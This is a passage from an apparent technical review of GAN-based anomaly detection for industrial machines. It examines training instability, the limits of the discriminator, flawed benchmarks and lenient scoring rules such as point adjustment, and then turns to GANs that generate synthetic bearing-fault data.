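A GAN detector's performance can also vary widely from one epoch (a pass through the training data) to the next. MAD-GAN's recall rose quickly in the first few epochs, then fluctuated, mostly above 60%, for the rest of the 100 epochs that Li and colleagues ran. Across their window lengths, recall ranged from roughly 50% to 100%. MAD-GAN's F1 on the WADI water network was generally below 0.2, although the best result was 0.37. Li and colleagues saw similar swings in the bidirectional GAN of Zenati and colleagues, which did not improve with further training.

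The choice of version therefore matters a lot. Li and colleagues published three results for MAD-GAN on the SWaT treatment plant, each of which was the best on a different measure.

| Chosen for best | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 99.99% | 54.80% | 0.70 |
| Recall | 12.20% | 99.98% | 0.22 |
| F1 | 98.97% | 63.74% | 0.77 |

About 12% of the SWaT test data was anomalous. The version with the best recall must therefore have also flagged about 98% of the normal data, making it barely different from an alarm that is always on. Li and colleagues named recall as their main measure because they wanted to catch every attack, but choosing an epoch by recall alone may produce a detector like this one.

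All three choices also require labelled anomalies, which a plant with no recorded faults does not have. An engineer could instead stop training when the synthetic data look realistic. Li and colleagues measured realism with maximum mean discrepancy, a statistic that compares two sets of samples and needs no fault labels. The statistic settled after 30 to 50 rounds of training, but recall kept fluctuating, so realistic output did not identify a good detector. Low reconstruction error on fresh healthy data is no more reliable, because a model that can copy anything, faults included, will also have a low error.

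*Old is Gold* (Zaheer, Lee and colleagues, 2020) reports the same instability in surveillance video. The AUC of its baseline, which used the generator and discriminator together, fluctuated substantially even between consecutive epochs. Stopping training too early leaves the generator poor, while training too long makes the synthetic data so realistic that they confuse the discriminator.

Their solution is to briefly retrain the discriminator, after the usual training, to tell good reconstructions from bad ones. Some of the bad examples come from a copy of the generator saved at an early epoch, when its reconstructions were still poor. Others are artificial anomalies, made by averaging two of the old generator's reconstructions and passing the result through the current generator. The retraining raised the AUC by 5.2 percentage points to 98.1% and made the results much steadier across epochs.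 However, Zaheer and colleagues chose 20 to 30 epochs for the initial training because the baseline peaked in that range, and they needed labels to see those peaks.

Averaging the scores of several GANs avoids having to choose one. Han, Chen and Liu (2020), in *GAN Ensemble for Anomaly Detection*, train several generators and discriminators in random pairs and average the anomaly scores from every pairing. With three of each, the average covers nine scores, so one badly trained pair has less influence. They report that ensembles clearly outperformed single models for all four GAN designs they tried. An engineer can do this without labelled faults, but it will not help if every generator has failed to learn the same start-up.

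### What the discriminator can recognise

Li and colleagues call the discriminator a direct tool for anomaly detection because it can tell synthetic windows from real ones, which equates synthetic data with anomalies. The derivation of the formula for the best possible discriminator gives good reason to doubt this argument.

For a fixed generator, the objective is a sum over all possible windows:

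V = ∫ [p_data(x)·log D(x) + p_G(x)·log(1 − D(x))] dx

The discriminator can choose its output for each window separately. At one window, write a for p_data(x), b for p_G(x) and y for D(x). The discriminator has to maximise a·log y + b·log(1 − y). The slope of this expression is a/y − b/(1 − y), which is zero when y = a/(a + b). The expression curves downwards everywhere, so this point is the maximum, which gives the earlier formula:

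D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_G(x))

| Type of window | p_data | p_G | D* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, and the generator makes too few like it | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.75 |
| Healthy, and the generator is perfect | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| A poor imitation that never occurs in reality | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Worn bearing, absent from both real and synthetic data | 0 | 0 | Undefined |

In the last row, both terms are zero whatever the discriminator outputs, so training does not constrain its output for a worn bearing.

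*Anomaly Detection via Minimum Likelihood Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) describes how the discriminator eventually becomes worse at detecting anomalies as the generator improves. Early synthetic data are nearly random, so they act as weak anomalies and the discriminator learns a loose boundary around the normal data. The boundary tightens as the synthetic data improve, but the discriminator's output eventually approaches ½ everywhere. *Anomaly detection with Wasserstein GAN* (2018) quotes a warning from the original GAN's author that "the discriminator is not a generalized detector of weird things." It can be expected to recognise a worn bearing only if the generator has produced something similar.

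Han and colleagues offer a partial defence. Real training uses a limited number of windows, and real generators never match them perfectly. They prove that for a Wasserstein critic, wherever the generator produces data,

D*(x) = max_i [D*(x_i) − ‖x − x_i‖]

where x_i are the training windows. If every training window has a critic value of 2.0 and a synthetic window is 0.5 away from the nearest, that window gets 1.5. The critic therefore does score strange windows lower, and some of the generator's failures may happen to resemble faults. But the theorem does not cover windows outside the generator's range. For a worn bearing at the same distance of 0.5, the limit on the critic's slope would by itself allow any value from 1.5 to 2.5, so the fault could even look more normal than the healthy data.

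If a plant has a few recorded faults, engineers can include them in training. *Anomaly Detection by Leveraging Incomplete Anomalous Knowledge with Anomaly-Aware Bidirectional GANs* (2022) changes the objective so that the best discriminator gives low values to known anomalies. This discourages the generator from producing anything like them, but the generator may still produce data that resembles new kinds of fault.

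In practice, most detectors get most of their signal from reconstruction error. TadGAN's critic alone scored about half as well as reconstruction error alone. Geiger and colleagues also found it far less consistent across datasets, with a standard deviation of 0.237 compared with about 0.09 for the reconstruction errors, and it scored below 0.03 on two of the Yahoo datasets. A weak critic does limited harm to a detector that relies mainly on reconstruction, but it is a serious problem for one that gives the critic's output a large weight.

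### When the model reproduces the defect

Reconstruction error fails in the opposite way when the model is too flexible. In the worked example, the generator could not match the worn bearing's vibration of 0.70 and temperature of 0.60. If a more flexible model reproduced them as 0.67 and 0.58, the residual would be only 0.05, the same as on the healthy afternoon, and the anomaly score would miss a fault that is plain in the raw readings.

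Geiger and colleagues suspect that the autoencoders in their comparison fit the anomalies along with the rest of the data, and they suggest that adversarial training does not have this problem. On two synthetic Yahoo datasets in which nearly all the anomalies lasted a single time step, the two autoencoders had average F1 scores of 0.21 and 0.08, compared with 0.64 for TadGAN and 0.53 for MAD-GAN.

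That second claim is too strong. Zaheer and colleagues say that generators with an encoder and decoder may reconstruct unseen anomalies unexpectedly well, even after adversarial training. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge later in their paper that better reconstruction might overfit to anomalies, and they call for more experiments.

Mode collapse is harder to fix because the remedy can make the detector miss faults. An engineer who gives the generator more capacity so that it covers start-up may also enable it to reproduce the signals of a worn bearing. Checking for missed faults requires faulty data, because healthy data can only show whether the false alarms have stopped.

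### Faults hidden in the training data

The model can also learn a fault as part of normal operation. If the pump's bearing was already wearing during the last three weeks of a ten-week training record, and nobody noticed, the generator will learn to reproduce those vibrations as normal. The better the GAN was trained, the more reliably it would miss that fault.

In *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues (2026) try to remove such examples before training the detector. Their method, Bopeto, trains a simple autoencoder for only ten rounds. After each round, it measures the cosine similarity between every example and its reconstruction, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction. It then takes the standard deviation of each example's round-to-round changes in similarity.

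For a healthy window, the similarity might climb smoothly from 0.80 to 0.85, 0.88 and 0.90. These changes of 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02 have a standard deviation of about 0.01. In a faulty window, the similarity might jump from 0.50 to 0.75, fall to 0.60 and rise to 0.82, and the standard deviation of the changes would be about 0.18. The program uses an isolation forest, an older method that looks for points that are easy to separate from the rest, to pick out the unusual values, and then deletes those examples.

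Masakuna and colleagues added known anomalies to the training data of ten datasets and compared detectors trained before and after cleaning. Cleaning improved F1 by an average of 11.2% across eight models. For one of these, ALAD, the later GAN detector from Zenati's group, mean F1 over the ten datasets rose from 0.57 to 0.63. Nearly half of that gain came from one set of heartbeat recordings, where F1 rose from 0.29 to 0.56 and varied widely between tests. A second table in the paper lists the heartbeat gain as only 0.10, so the figures for individual datasets should be treated with some caution.

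The method became less effective when anomalies made up more than about 23% of the training data, and they would make up 30% of the pump's record. The method also assumes that anomalies are scattered and rare, whereas three weeks of gradual wear would produce thousands of similar windows. None of the ten datasets contained readings from industrial machines, although two consisted of industrial inspection photographs.

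Cleaning can also bring back the start-up problem. Bopeto kept at least 90% of the healthy examples, but it deleted some even when the data contained no anomalies. Most of its mistakes were in sparse regions of the data or at their edges, where rare healthy states are likely to be. A program that deletes up to 10% of the healthy windows could remove every start-up if start-ups are only 5% of the record. An engineer should therefore review the proposed deletions before the program makes them.

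### Alarms for the wrong reason

A detector can correctly flag a faulty item for reasons unrelated to the fault. In *Can I trust my anomaly detection system?*, Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2024) looked for such cases in a VAE-GAN, which combines a GAN's discriminator with a variational autoencoder. A variational autoencoder encodes each input as a distribution over latent points instead of a single point. They trained the model on photographs of undamaged hazelnuts and screws from MVTec, a public collection of images for industrial inspection, and used the largest difference between any pixel and its reconstruction as the anomaly score.

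The detector classified 90% of the hazelnut images and 80% of the screw images correctly, using a threshold chosen on those same test images. It flagged 62 of 70 damaged hazelnuts and 97 of 119 defective screws, but it also wrongly flagged 3 of 40 good hazelnuts and 10 of 41 good screws.

Rashid and colleagues then used two explanation methods to find which parts of each image contributed to the reconstruction error. LIME divides the image into about 100 segments, replaces random combinations of them with their reconstructions, and fits a simple linear model to estimate each segment's contribution. SHAP divides the image into progressively finer regions and estimates how much each one adds to the error on average across many combinations. Each explanation used 5,000 altered images and took about 20 seconds on a laptop. The dataset marks where each defect is, so they could measure how well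 the explanation overlapped with it.

Both methods highlighted a small crack in one hazelnut. On another with a cut in its shell, both missed the cut and highlighted the top of the nut, where the reconstruction was inaccurate. Rashid and colleagues conclude that the detector flagged many items for wrong or misleading reasons. These detections count as successes in an accuracy figure, but the same reconstruction error could just as easily raise an alarm on an undamaged nut.

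Some of the errors came from the explanations. On a hazelnut with a small hole, LIME highlighted the border of the nut, but it did better when the researchers drew the segments around the known defect. The detector also raises an alarm based on the single largest pixel difference, while the explanations divide up the mean squared error over the whole image. A large, slightly blurred area can therefore dominate the explanation even if one pixel in a crack triggered the alarm. The results are good evidence that the reconstructions contain misleading errors, but weaker evidence of what triggered any particular alarm.

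*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) calls such mistakes Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. It notes that explanation has received comparatively little attention in anomaly detection. *ShapBPT* (2026) returned to a VAE-GAN on the MVTec images, using a method that divides each picture according to its content to help separate real defects from reconstruction noise.

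Sensor data make the check easier because each sensor is already a separate segment. After a technician finds a worn bearing, an engineer can see whether vibration and temperature made up most of the residual. If most of it came from the speed sensor, the alarm was probably correct only by chance.

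## What benchmark scores show about GAN detectors

Most of the evidence for GAN detectors comes from a few public test sets that researchers reuse across papers. A high score may be due to a good detector, but it may also be due to obvious anomalies or a generous scoring rule.

### What the test sets contain

SWaT and WADI, the water test beds that Li and colleagues used for MAD-GAN, are the benchmarks most like an industrial plant. Researchers also use the Server Machine Dataset (SMD), telemetry from two NASA missions (the SMAP satellite and the Mars Science Laboratory, or MSL) and the UCR archive, a newer collection of single signals. The figures below come from *Position* (Sarfraz, Chen and colleagues, 2024), *TimeSeAD* (Wagner, Michels and colleagues, 2023) and *Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026).

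| Test set | Source of the data | Anomalies | Share of test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | Water treatment test bed, 51 sensors and actuators | Staged attacks | 12% |
| WADI | Water distribution test bed, 127 sensors | Staged attacks | 9% |
| SMAP and MSL | Spacecraft, one measurement per series plus coded commands | Unusual telemetry | Over 10% |
| SMD | 28 servers, 38 readings each | Unusual server behaviour | 4% |
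| UCR archive | 250 single signals from medicine, industry, sport and other fields | One per signal | 0.3% (median) |

The benchmarks in the first four rows contain attacks, spacecraft problems and computer problems, so even a perfect score on all of them would be little evidence that a detector can find a worn bearing.

One unusually long attack in SWaT also affects nearly every score on the dataset. Wagner and colleagues found that it lasts almost 36,000 time steps. The full test record has about 450,000 steps, of which 12% are anomalous, so this attack accounts for roughly two-thirds of the anomalous data. A detector that flagged only this attack, from start to finish, would have 100% precision, 66% recall and an F1 of 0.79. MAD-GAN's best result was close to that, with 99% precision, 64% recall and an F1 of 0.77, though this does not prove that it found only the longest attack.

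In both water test beds, normal behaviour changes sharply in the second half of the test period. Some attacks also have effects that appear only after the labelled period ends, so a detector that flags those effects loses points for false alarms. Wagner and colleagues conclude that neither dataset is suitable for comparing detectors.

Papers use different versions of WADI, and some leave out sensors without listing them or explaining why. Sarfraz and colleagues tested USAD, a detector in which two autoencoders train against each other, on two versions. Its F1 was 0.28 with all 127 sensors and 0.54 with 112. The share of anomalous data also differs between the versions, so the missing sensors may not explain the whole gap. Either way, a new detector could score nearly twice as high as an older one just because it was tested on the easier version.

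### Four flaws in the older test sets

*Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* (Wu and Keogh, 2020) describes four flaws in the Yahoo, Numenta, NASA and SMD data.

Many of the problems are trivial by Wu and Keogh's definition, meaning that one line of basic MATLAB code can solve them. One such line flags any reading that differs from the previous one by more than a fixed amount. Lines like this solved 316 of the 367 Yahoo series, or 86%. Wu and Keogh searched for the best settings separately for each series, so nobody could deploy the result as a detector. Still, the result shows that the anomalies are easy to spot, which may help explain why ARIMA, a much simpler forecasting model, beat even TadGAN's headline scores on two of the four Yahoo datasets.

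Some test sets have far too many anomalies. In three of the NASA series, a single continuous anomaly fills more than half of the test data. Several related anomalies in one series also make scores hard to interpret. Wu and Keogh imagine a weakening pump that underfills a tank on ten successive nights. If one detector catches only the first night and another only the last, both find one anomaly in ten, but the first would prevent ten bad batches and the second only one. However, a test set with very few anomalies gives only a rough estimate of recall, so a high density is sometimes a reasonable compromise.

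Benchmark labels are often wrong. In one MSL series, a varying signal freezes three times, but only one freeze is labeled as an anomaly. A detector that finds all three is therefore scored as making one correct detection and raising two false alarms.

Anomalies in the Yahoo and NASA data tend to come near the end of a series, because recording often stops when a system fails. A program that always flags the last point therefore has an excellent chance of being right.

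Wu and Keogh built the UCR archive to avoid these problems. Each series has exactly one anomaly, and the detector has to pick its most likely location. The score is the share of series in which it picks correctly. In one example, the anomaly is a subtle change in a patient's pulse signal, and an electrocardiogram recorded at the same time confirms that the heart beat abnormally.

This design makes scores easy to understand, but it leaves out two things that matter for the pump. Because each series is known to contain exactly one anomaly, a detector needs no threshold, and the test does not measure false alarms. Wu and Keogh acknowledge this and recommend measuring false alarms separately. Each series is also a single signal, so the archive cannot be used to test whether a detector has learned how vibration depends on speed.

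### How one lucky flag becomes 100

Many papers on time series use a scoring rule called point adjustment. If the detector flags any point in an anomalous stretch, the rule counts every point in that stretch as correctly flagged.

Suppose 10,000 seconds of data from the pump include one anomaly that lasts 100 seconds. A poor detector flags one second of the anomaly and 20 scattered seconds of normal operation. The table shows the detector's F1 score under four scoring rules.

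| Scoring rule | Correct | False | Missed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each second counts separately | 1 | 20 | 99 | 0.02 |
| Point adjustment | 100 | 20 | 0 | 0.91 |
| Each anomaly counts once | 1 | 20 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Each anomaly counts by the logarithm of its length | 4.6 | 20 | 0 | 0.32 |

*Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022) explains that point adjustment is used because one alert at any time during an anomaly may be enough for someone to react. Si, Li and colleagues (2024), in *TimeSeriesBench*, agree that operators mainly need one alert per incident. That is a good reason to count the anomaly as found, but not to count it 100 times while each false alarm counts once. Si and colleagues therefore proposed the logarithmic rule in the last row, which gives long anomalies more weight than short ones but limits the difference.

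Random guessing scores well under point adjustment because a long anomaly is hard to miss completely. If a program flags 5% of all seconds at random, it has a 99.4% chance of hitting a 100-second anomaly at least once. *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (2021) showed that random anomaly scores could match the best published detectors under this rule. Lyu reproduced the effect on artificial data, where random scores reached an F1 of 0.89.

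Sarfraz and colleagues found the same on the real test sets. Random scores had a point-adjusted F1 of 0.96 on SWaT, higher than any of the deep detectors they tested, and 0.89 on SMD. Without point adjustment, the SWaT F1 fell to 0.22, the same as for a detector that flags every moment. The paper describes the random detector as flagging each moment with a probability of one half, but on SWaT that rate would give an adjusted F1 of only about 0.36. A score of 0.96 requires a much lower rate, such as 1%, so their code probably drew random scores and then chose the best threshold.

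GAN papers use different scoring methods. Li and colleagues scored each time point separately for MAD-GAN, so point adjustment did not inflate its F1 of 0.77 on SWaT. Sarfraz and colleagues say the USAD paper was among those that helped spread point adjustment. When they tested USAD on SWaT, its F1 was 0.83 with the adjustment and 0.77 without it. They add that almost all recent papers on deep detectors use point adjustment, often without clearly saying so.

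TadGAN's rule is lenient in another way, because it accepts any overlap between a flagged stretch and an anomaly. A detector that flagged the entire record as one long stretch would get a perfect score, but the poor detector in the table would get 0.09, because its 20 scattered flags count as 20 separate errors. F1 scores from these papers therefore cannot be compared with each other.

### Deep detectors against simple ones

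Sarfraz and colleagues also compared published deep detectors with methods that take a few lines of code. The simplest needs no training; it treats the sensor readings at one moment as a vector and uses the vector's length as the anomaly score. Another measures the distance from the current readings to the most similar ones in the normal training data. A third reconstructs the readings with principal component analysis (PCA) and uses the reconstruction error as the score.

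The table gives F1 scores without point adjustment. GDN is a neural network that forecasts each sensor from related sensors, and TranAD is a transformer with an adversarial training phase.

| Detector | SWaT | WADI (127 sensors) | SMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the reading vector | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Distance to nearest normal readings | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| PCA error | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
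| USAD | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| TranAD | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| GDN | 0.81 | 0.35 | 0.53 |

PCA did best on all three datasets. On SWaT, vector length, which needs no training, scored slightly higher than USAD. Every detector used the threshold that worked best on the test labels, so all of these scores are higher than a plant could expect.

The PCA result also casts doubt on MAD-GAN's apparent advantage. On SWaT, Li and colleagues reported an F1 of 0.23 for PCA and 0.77 for MAD-GAN, but Sarfraz and colleagues got 0.83 with nominally the same PCA method. The second group kept 30 components, rescaled the errors and scored each moment by its largest error on any sensor. They also chose the rescaling that gave the best result; the alternatives gave 0.76 and 0.80 on SWaT. The two groups may also have prepared the data differently, so comparing 0.83 with 0.77 is not a fair test of PCA against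 the GAN. But even the lowest of the three PCA results is more than three times the 0.23 that Li and colleagues used as a baseline.

To find out what the deep detectors had learned, Sarfraz and colleagues tried to replace them with linear models. They recorded each trained network's outputs on its training data, then trained a single linear layer to produce the same outputs from the same inputs. A linear layer can only multiply each reading by a fixed weight and add up the results, so it could not represent the pump's vibration peak at 2,000 revolutions per minute.

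The linear copies detected anomalies about as well as the originals. GDN's F1 on SWaT went from 0.810 to 0.808, and TranAD's from 0.799 to 0.800. On the 112-sensor version of WADI, GDN fell from 0.571 to 0.543, while TranAD rose from 0.511 to 0.572. Any more complicated relations the networks learned between sensors contributed little to finding these anomalies. The experiment did not include a GAN whose generator starts from random numbers, so it is only indirect evidence about MAD-GAN or TadGAN.

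Defenders of complex models can argue that easy test sets cannot show what these models add. If every attack pushes some sensor far outside its normal range, a simple method will catch every attack and a better method cannot improve on that. Wu and Keogh partly agree, writing that a one-line solution does not make a complex method useless. Wagner and colleagues argue that a fair test of deep learning needs a lot of data and many sensors related in complicated ways.

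Sarfraz and colleagues also offer some support for this defence. The detectors they tested largely found and missed the same anomalies, so the researchers describe current datasets as both too easy and too hard. Most methods find the easy anomalies and almost none find the hard ones, which leaves few cases that could separate a good detector from a mediocre one. The defence is plausible, but it only explains why a GAN's advantage might not show up in the scores. Showing that the advantage exists still requires a test in which the simple methods fail and the GAN succeeds.

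### Replacements for point adjustment

The easiest fix is to make point adjustment stricter. The PA%K rule credits the whole anomaly only if the detector flags at least K% of it. In Lyu's artificial data, requiring 20% reduced the F1 of random scores from 0.90 to 0.28, and requiring 50% reduced it to 0.18. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) describes another variant that gives credit only if the first flag comes soon after the anomaly begins. This suits a sudden failure, where a late alarm is useless, but is harder to apply to a worn bearing because nobody knows exactly when the wear began.

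Other measures drop the adjustment altogether. Sylligardos, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection*, explain the main ones:

- Range-based precision and recall consider how much of each anomaly the flags cover, where in the anomaly they fall and whether they are broken into fragments.
- Affiliation matches each flag to the nearest anomaly and scores it by its distance in time, so near misses earn credit.
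- Volume under the surface (VUS) adds a buffer before and after each anomaly, in which flags earn partial credit, and averages the results over many thresholds and buffer lengths.

With a 20-second buffer, a flag 10 seconds before the anomaly gets a credit of √(1 − 10/40), or about 0.87. At the outer edge of the buffer, the credit is 0.71.

One version of VUS, VUS-ROC, is based on recall and the false alarm rate, and the other, VUS-PR, is based on precision and recall. The difference matters when anomalies are rare. Random scores give an ordinary area under the ROC curve (AUC) of about 0.5 whatever the proportion of anomalous points, but their area under the precision-recall curve is close to that proportion, which is below 0.01 for a typical UCR series.

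A large buffer can still inflate VUS-PR. Sylligardos and colleagues found that the average VUS-PR of random scores rose from 0.03 with no buffer to 0.16 with buffers of up to 128 steps. In one example, a detector that fluctuated across the whole series had a VUS-PR of 0.69, while one that reacted only near the three anomalies had 0.61. Their own version of the measure sets a buffer for each anomaly and subtracts the value expected from random scores. With this version, the first detector scored 0.26 and the second 0.61.

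### What happens when researchers report their best run

In July 2026, Lyu tested whether detectors with no skill could exploit the replacement measures. For each series, Lyu generated 41 attempts that contained no information about the anomaly, including random noise, random walks, single spikes at random places and regular spikes. An attempt succeeded if its score reached 90% of the best result from six real detectors, among them PCA and nearest-neighbour distance. Lyu called a measure gameable if this happened on at least a quarter of the series.

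The table gives the share of the 250 UCR series on which the no-skill attempts succeeded.

| Measure | One attempt | Best of 10 | Best of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1 | 11% | 60% | 98% |
| VUS-ROC | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| PA%K, K = 50% | 2% | 8% | 14% |
| VUS-PR | 2% | 5% | 8% |

A single attempt was not enough to game any of the replacement measures, on UCR or the five other test sets. Gaming affiliation F1 required the best of three attempts, and gaming the ROC measures required the best of 9 to 11.

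A random walk can get a high ROC score because each UCR series has only one anomaly, and the walk may happen to be high during it. Someone who tries many random walks can keep the one that scores best. Its precision will still be low, since most of its other high values fall on normal data. Affiliation is also unreliable, because it penalizes timing errors so little that a single random attempt typically scores 0.68, and a detector can miss the anomaly by four times its length and still get a nearly perfect score.

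The precision-recall measures could sometimes be exploited too. On the Numenta data, the best of 41 attempts succeeded on 25% of series under VUS-PR and on 35% under range-based F1. On SMD, almost no measure was easy to exploit, because the real detectors did well there. Lyu did not test SWaT or WADI, the datasets most relevant to industry.

Reporting only the best run is especially tempting with GANs because their performance is so unstable, and the headline figures for MAD-GAN and TadGAN were both the best of several results. Both groups reported F1, which is harder to inflate with a random detector than affiliation or ROC scores. However, Lyu points out that a detector with some real skill gains at least as much from repeated attempts as a random one. Lyu recommends reporting a single run or stating the number of attempts, which few readers could work out from a table of best results.

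### Where GANs stand among current detectors

TSB-AD, published in 2024, is a large benchmark that tries to correct most of these problems. According to *No Scale Left Behind* (2026), it contains 1,070 series from 40 older collections, with separate lists of files for tuning and final testing. Its main measure is VUS-PR.

Park and Kang (2026), in *PaAno*, used it to compare their own detector with 39 others on single signals and 31 on groups of signals. None of the neural detectors they name is a conventional GAN or a diffusion model. The closest to a GAN are USAD and the pretrained model DADA, which has two decoders that train adversarially. The table gives VUS-PR scores and ranks for a selection of detectors. A dash means the detector is not in Park and Kang's main results.

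| Detector | Type | Single signals | Several signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaAno | Small convolutional network | 0.53 (1st) | 0.43 (1st) |
| KAN-AD | Small neural network | 0.40 (3rd) | 0.40 (2nd) |
| PCA | Classical | 0.42 (2nd) | 0.31 (3rd) |
| MOMENT, fine-tuned | Foundation model | 0.39 (5th) | – |
| USAD | Adversarial autoencoders | 0.36 (10th) | – |
| iTransformer | Transformer | 0.32 (16th) | 0.30 (8th) |
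| DADA | Adversarial decoders | 0.31 (18th) | 0.31 (3rd) |
| TimesFM | Foundation model | 0.30 (19th) | – |
| Anomaly Transformer | Transformer | 0.12 (below 20th) | 0.12 (below 20th) |

Neither DADA nor USAD, which both use adversarial training, beat PCA. Both were clearly worse than PCA on single signals, though DADA tied with it on multiple signals. PCA was also faster, averaging 0.1 seconds per multi-signal series compared with 2.1 seconds for DADA. Park and Kang had an obvious interest in PaAno's result, but less in whether PCA beat USAD.

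Newer and larger models did not do much better. A time-series foundation model is a large network trained in advance on many kinds of series, so engineers can apply it to a new machine with little or no further training. MOMENT, a foundation model with about 110 million parameters, came fifth on single-signal data, behind PCA. Si and colleagues likewise found in 2024 that general time-series models struggled to beat models designed for anomaly detection. Even the top score on data with several signals was only 0.43.

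Independent comparisons that include a true GAN are harder to find. *A Comparative Study on Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Time Series* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2022) included BeatGAN among 14 methods. Much of the remaining evidence comes from groups presenting their own detectors. Geiger and colleagues ranked MAD-GAN below ARIMA when they introduced TadGAN, and Wu and Zhang ranked TadGAN below diffusion models when they introduced DiffGAN. There is no good basis for placing MAD-GAN or TadGAN in the TSB-AD table, and the results for USAD and DADA are at best a rough guide to where the two GANs would rank.

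A benchmark average may also be a poor guide to a particular plant. *Detect, Explain, Interpret* (2026) notes that none of several surveys of the field found a detector that suits every kind of data. An engineer considering a GAN for the pump would learn more by comparing it with PCA and a nearest-neighbour method on the pump's own record, using the same threshold rule for all three.

A few labelled faults might help more than a change of detector. In *Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm in Time Series Anomaly Detection*, Zhong, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared a small recurrent network trained on labelled anomalies with more complex detectors that had no labels. Over five datasets and six measures, the network's average score was 54.7 out of 100, which was 39% higher than the average for detectors that learn only from normal data. The 39% is relative to that group's average, not its best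 detector. The main version of the network also uses data from after the moment it is scoring, because it reads each window in both directions. But the advantage persisted when Zhong and colleagues reduced the number of labelled events, which is closer to the situation of a plant that has recorded only a few faults.

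## How GANs make synthetic fault data

Engineers also use GANs to make extra fault examples for training a diagnostic classifier. The generator learns from the few real faults, and engineers add its output to the classifier's training set.

Most of this work concerns rolling bearings. Researchers first applied GANs to bearing faults in 2018 and had published more than 200 studies by 2025. The obstacles they report most often are imbalanced data, unstable training and a shortage of data. Engineers want to use GANs to relieve that shortage, but it also makes the GANs harder to train.

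### From a vibration signal to a training set

A chip in a bearing's race causes a sharp knock each time a ball rolls over it. An accelerometer on the housing records the knocks as regular pulses, and their spacing depends on which part is damaged. A classifier can therefore learn to tell a damaged inner race from a damaged outer race.

Jalayer, Kaboli and colleagues (2022), in *Fault Detection and Diagnosis with Imbalanced and Noisy Data*, use a typical pipeline. Their signals come from the Case Western Reserve University (CWRU) dataset, whose makers used electric sparks to cut small pits into the bearings of a motor. The program divides each recording into windows of 800 readings, about a fifteenth of a second, and then works through five steps:

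1. It splits the windows into training, validation and test sets.
2. It trains a Wasserstein GAN on the rare fault's training windows and generates new ones until that fault is as common as the others.
3. It converts the real and synthetic windows into spectra. A Fourier transform gives the strength of the vibration at each frequency, and a wavelet transform shows how those strengths change during the window.
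4. It trains the classifier on the mixture.
5. It tests the classifier on real windows only.

Other groups convert the signals to images before training the GAN, so the generator produces images instead of waveforms. *A Safe-Domain Generative Adversarial Network with Swin Transformer* converts each vibration segment into a greyscale wavelet image of 128 × 128 pixels. Engineers can then reuse networks developed for photographs, but *CWMS-GAN* warns that the conversion can lose the periodicity and the fault pulses, which are the features that identify a bearing fault. Scaling the brightness of each image separately also makes a weak vibration and a strong one with the same pattern look identical.

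### Conditional GANs and the fault label

An ordinary GAN trained on several faults produces them in no particular order, and nobody has labelled its output. A conditional GAN solves this by giving the fault label y to both networks. With the Wasserstein loss, the objective becomes

V = E[C(x, y)] − E[C(G(z, y), y)]

where C is the critic, x is a real window with label y, and G(z, y) is the window that the generator makes from the random list z when asked for that fault. The critic needs the label as well. Without it, the generator could answer every request for an inner-race fault with a realistic outer-race fault and pay no penalty. As before, a gradient penalty limits the critic's slope.

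*A Gradient-Penalized Conditional TimeGAN* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds the label and the Wasserstein loss to TimeGAN, an existing design for time series. In TimeGAN, an embedding network compresses each window of readings into a sequence of short codes, and a recovery network turns codes back into readings. The generator learns to produce codes rather than readings, and the discriminator learns to distinguish them from the codes of real windows. An additional loss trains the generator to predict each real code from the ones before it, so that the synthetic signal develops over time as a real one does.

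The training data began as 150 healthy windows from a bearing test rig and 10 windows of each fault. Each window lasts 40 milliseconds, so the generator had at most 0.4 seconds of vibration to learn each fault from. Its synthetic windows brought each fault up to 150, so the classifier trained on equal numbers of every condition. On real test windows, the classifier was 85% accurate without synthetic data, 92% with data from the original TimeGAN, 95.5% with the new loss, and 98.75% with both the new loss and the label.

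### Turning healthy signals into faulty ones

Conditional generation still requires real examples of the fault at the speed and load of interest. A plant might have recorded a damaged bearing at one speed and only healthy bearings at the others. Ahang, Jalayer and colleagues (2022), in *Synthesizing Rolling Bearing Fault Samples in New Conditions*, adapted an image-translation method that can turn a picture of a street by day into one of the same street by night. Their N2FGAN (normal-to-fault GAN) translates a healthy vibration signal into a faulty one.

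The generator receives a healthy window instead of random numbers. It compresses the window and rebuilds it as a faulty one, and direct links from the compressing layers to the rebuilding layers preserve detail. The discriminator receives pairs of windows, one healthy and the other a real or synthetic faulty one. The generator's loss is the usual adversarial term plus 100 times the mean absolute difference between the synthetic window and a real faulty window. After training the model at the recorded speed, the engineer feeds in healthy windows from a new speed and gets synthetic faulty windows for that speed.

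Recordings of healthy and damaged bearings are paired more loosely than two photographs of the same street, because a bearing is never healthy and damaged at the same moment. The knocks in the target window therefore have no natural counterpart in the healthy window.

Ahang and colleagues trained the generator on CWRU data at 1,797 revolutions per minute and used it to generate inner-race fault data at 1,772, 1,750 and 1,730. These speeds are so close that the shaft makes 1.28 turns in a window of 512 readings at the highest speed and 1.23 at the lowest. The results are therefore weak evidence that the method would work on a pump whose speed varies from 1,500 to 2,000 revolutions per minute and passes through a resonance.

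### PR-GAN and borderline signals

A third design aims to generate signals near the boundary between healthy and faulty, where maintenance planners most need guidance. Trained classifiers rarely give real signals an intermediate fault probability. In *Generating Bearing Vibration Signals at User-Specified Fault Probabilities* (Alavi, Shojaeinasab and colleagues, 2026), only about 3% of CWRU windows scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

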